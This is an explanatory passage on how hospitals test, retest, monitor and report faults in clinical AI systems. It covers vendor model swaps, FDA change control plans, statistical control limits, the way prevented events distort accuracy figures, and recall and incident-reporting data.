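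CHAI turned to partnerships with companies that help hospitals manage and monitor AI. One partner, BeeKeeper AI, tests heart failure models from different vendors on patient data from two medical schools, which is close to what a lab would have done. The US health department has also rejected CHAI as a private body for vetting AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

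The services that have appeared since then mostly examine organisations rather than products. URAC, an accreditation body, launched an AI programme in September 2025, and its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that it assesses "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". The Consumer Technology Association published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month, but companies declare their own compliance and the standard doesn't cover generative AI. A hospital can't learn from either scheme how many of its patients a system would miss.

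Some newer efforts may help more. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that US states are setting up their own programmes to test healthcare AI. DHInsights describes a plan by the national association of community health centres for a shared list of digital tools, modelled on the lists health systems use to choose drugs based on evidence and price. For now, a small hospital's best option is probably to share analysts and test results with similar hospitals that use the same record software.

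### When the supplier changes the software

A good pilot result may no longer hold after a software update. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices.

The hardest case is a product whose supplier replaces the underlying language model. The new model can respond differently to the same instructions, leave out different facts or sound more certain. The supplier may have to switch, because the company that makes the model can withdraw the old version.

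A new model may still be unsafe to use even if it makes fewer errors on average than the old one. Suppose a hospital runs both models on the same 500 past cases. The old one makes serious errors in 25 cases and the new one in 20. The new model avoids 17 of the old errors but makes 12 new ones. Someone has to review those 12 new errors, because they may be more dangerous than the 17 it avoids, and clinicians who have learned to look for the old mistakes won't expect them.

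The test set should include the worst errors from the pilot, emergencies and records with missing data. The team should run each case several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Clinicians should grade the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Software may eventually do some of this grading. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a project in which several language models will evaluate AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations. Until such models prove reliable, doctors need to check a sample of their grades.

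How much to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Sensitivity, false alerts and daily workload, using stored scores |
| New data feed, scanner or file format | The connection, by sending the same cases through the old and new routes, then a short silent run |
| Model retrained for the same task | Accuracy, calibration and subgroups on recent records, then a silent run |
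| Underlying language model replaced | The fixed set of cases, repeated runs and stress tests, then a silent run and a random sample of live outputs |
| New layout or wording | How clinicians respond, including to outputs that the team knows are wrong |
| New task or new group of patients | Everything from the intended use onwards |

The hospital needs time to test a new version, so the contract should let it keep the old version until the tests are finished and return to it if the new one fails. If the old version is about to become unavailable and the new one hasn't passed, staff should go back to working without the system.

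### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of an authorised device usually needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

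In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an image reader might plan to retrain it on images from two more types of scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 90%. If the version passes, the maker can release it without another application. The maker cannot use the plan to release a version that fails or a change that the plan doesn't include.

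This is a reasonable way to regulate software that changes often, but hospitals still need local checks because the maker tests the new version on its own data, which may not cover the hospital's scanner or patients. A plan must also be specific, so it is unlikely to let a supplier switch to whatever language model comes out next year. The plans apply only to medical devices. For a product outside device regulation, such as the record summariser, the contract may be the only control on updates.

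Buyers should ask whether a product has a plan that lets its maker change it without a new clearance, which changes the plan allows and how the maker will announce them. With such a plan, two hospitals that bought the same device a year apart may be using different versions under the same clearance.

### What to monitor

Accuracy can also change without an update, so monitoring should combine signals that appear quickly with slower ones that matter more:

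| Signal | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or unusual inputs | Daily | A feed has failed or a laboratory has changed its units |
| Share of patients flagged | Daily or weekly | The inputs, the patients or the software have changed |
| Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, overall and by subgroup | Monthly to yearly, depending on the number of cases | Accuracy has changed, or staff are preventing the predicted events |
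| Overrides, with a random sample checked against the right answer | Monthly | Clinicians have stopped reading the output or have lost trust in it |
| Harm and near misses | Immediately, with a monthly review | A rare fault, or one that the other measures miss |

Ratings from users are a useful extra, but they tend to dwindle after a pilot, so the hospital can't rely on them.

*Control limits* help staff distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a system normally flags 170 of 1,000 patients a month. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.17 × 0.83), or about 12. Limits three standard deviations from the average run from 134 to 206, and chance alone would produce a count outside them about once in 370 months. Counts usually vary more than this formula assumes, so limits based on several months of the hospital's own data are better.

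Tighter limits catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms. With limits at two standard deviations, one measure will give a false alarm about every two years. A hospital that tracks ten measures this way will get one about every two months, and staff may start to ignore them just as they ignore false alerts about patients.

Changes in accuracy take much longer to detect than changes in the number of alerts. If a hospital has 20 cases a month and sensitivity is normally 80%, the lower three-standard-deviation limit for monthly sensitivity is 53%. If the true sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly figure would drop below that limit only about one month in 20. Small hospitals should therefore watch inputs and alert counts closely, and pool their accuracy results over longer periods or with other hospitals.

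Each system needs a named owner who sees these figures and has time to act on them. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, similarly advises hospitals to settle who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. In practice, this means deciding who can override an output, who can suspend the system across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to restart. Night staff should know how to switch it off without waiting for the vendor, and the hospital can run a drill to check that they can.

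### How a useful system can appear to get worse

Monitoring has an awkward problem that a silent trial avoids. If staff act on an alert and prevent the event, the alert looks false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the system. The system flags 80 of these patients and 90 others. In a silent trial, its sensitivity is 80% (80 of 100) and its positive predictive value is 47% (80 of 170).

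The hospital then shows the alerts to staff, and treatment prevents half of the 80 flagged deteriorations. The other 40 still happen, as do the 20 that the system missed. Measured sensitivity is now 40 out of 60, or 67%, and positive predictive value is 40 out of 170, or 24%. Both figures make the system look as if it is failing, although it is as good as it was before and has spared 40 patients. If treatment prevented 90% of the flagged deteriorations, measured sensitivity would fall further, to 29%, and positive predictive value to 5%.

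A system that really was failing could produce the same 67% and 24%. The last column of this table shows one, assuming that treatment prevents nothing:

| | Silent trial | Alerts shown, half prevented | System failing, none prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 170 | 170 | 279 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 67 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| All deteriorations | 100 | 60 | 100 |
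| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% | 24% |

Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, warn about this kind of apparent decline. A hospital that misreads it might switch off a useful system or retrain the model on the new records, in which many patients with dangerous signs did well because staff treated them. The retrained model could then learn to treat those signs as harmless and stop raising the alerts that had protected the patients. This is a serious risk of the regular retraining that Youssef and colleagues recommend.

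The most useful figure to watch is the number of unflagged patients who deteriorate. No alert prompted staff to treat them, so the number stays at 20 when the system works and rises to 33 when it fails. It will also rise if the hospital admits sicker patients or if staff become less careful with patients who have no alert, so the team should compare it with the total number of deteriorations and the number of alerts.

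Other checks avoid the problem in different ways:

- The team can run the current software on a fixed set of records from before the alerts went live. This reveals a change in the software, but not a change in the patients.
- Clinicians can read the charts of some flagged patients who did not deteriorate. If many had early signs of illness and received prompt treatment, the alerts were probably not false.
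- Analysts can follow patients who score just below the threshold. They receive no alert, so their outcomes still show whether the scores match the real risks in that range.
- The hospital can hide the alerts for a random share of patients, which gives the cleanest answer but may harm some of them.

The harm from hiding alerts is easy to estimate. If the hospital hides them for 100 of its 1,000 patients each month, about ten of the 100 will deteriorate, including four whose deterioration an alert would have prevented. After ten months, the hospital will have observed about 100 deteriorations without alerts, about 40 of which alerts would have prevented. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help, but easier to defend when the benefit is doubtful and an ethics board has approved the plan.

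The fall from 100 deteriorations to 60 is a before-and-after result, so it doesn't prove that the system helped. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model's performance, monitoring whether its benefit appears to last, and measuring its effect on patients. They propose rules for when a worrying signal should lead to a formal study. A hospital could, for example, investigate a broken data feed immediately but arrange a new comparison if deteriorations rose for two quarters without an obvious cause.

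### How much monitoring happens

Researchers have published little about monitoring in practice. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications that described specific methods, and only nine indicated that anyone had tested the methods in clinics or put them into use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched up to February 2026 for studies of any kind of evaluation after a model's development. It included 18, only some of which concerned monitoring of live systems. The direct evidence came mostly from radiology and rich countries.

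Although few studies of monitoring have been published, 58% of hospitals with predictive AI in the 2024 US survey described earlier reported monitoring most or all of their models. El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search for hospitals' internal reports, where most such work would appear. The shortage of published studies still leaves hospitals with little evidence about which methods catch problems in time. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when a hospital had already decided who would act on a warning and how.

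### Recalls and reports of errors

Hospitals also depend on others to tell them about faults. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. They counted 182 recalls, of which 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. The share of devices recalled within a year was much smaller, because the 182 recalls concerned only 60 devices (6% of the total), some of which were recalled several times.

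The 43% may also exaggerate how early recalls tend to come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. A better estimate accounts for how long each device had been on the market. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk was still highest in the first year, so a hospital that buys a new device should watch it especially closely and check for recall notices.

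The odds of a recall were about 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. That supports asking for clinical evidence, but it doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Recalls also reveal only some kinds of failure. For example, a threshold that suits one hospital but not another will probably never lead to a recall.

In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network for medical device problems to include errors by AI tools. ECRI describes the service as free and confidential. Its experts investigate each report, share their findings with the sender and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. Hospitals can report errors that staff caught in time as well as those that reached patients. Health Data Management reports that ECRI has begun to receive AI reports and has an FDA contract to help develop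 a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI outputs the respondents' organisations used. The share who were unsure may be the most worrying figure, since many of these people would be responsible for knowing.

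A reporting network is most valuable for faults that are too rare for one hospital to recognise. If a system seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a hospital that uses it on 5,000 patients a year will see about one case every two years and may well blame the illness. Forty such hospitals together would see about 20 cases a year. To connect those cases, investigators need to know the software version, the input, what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next.
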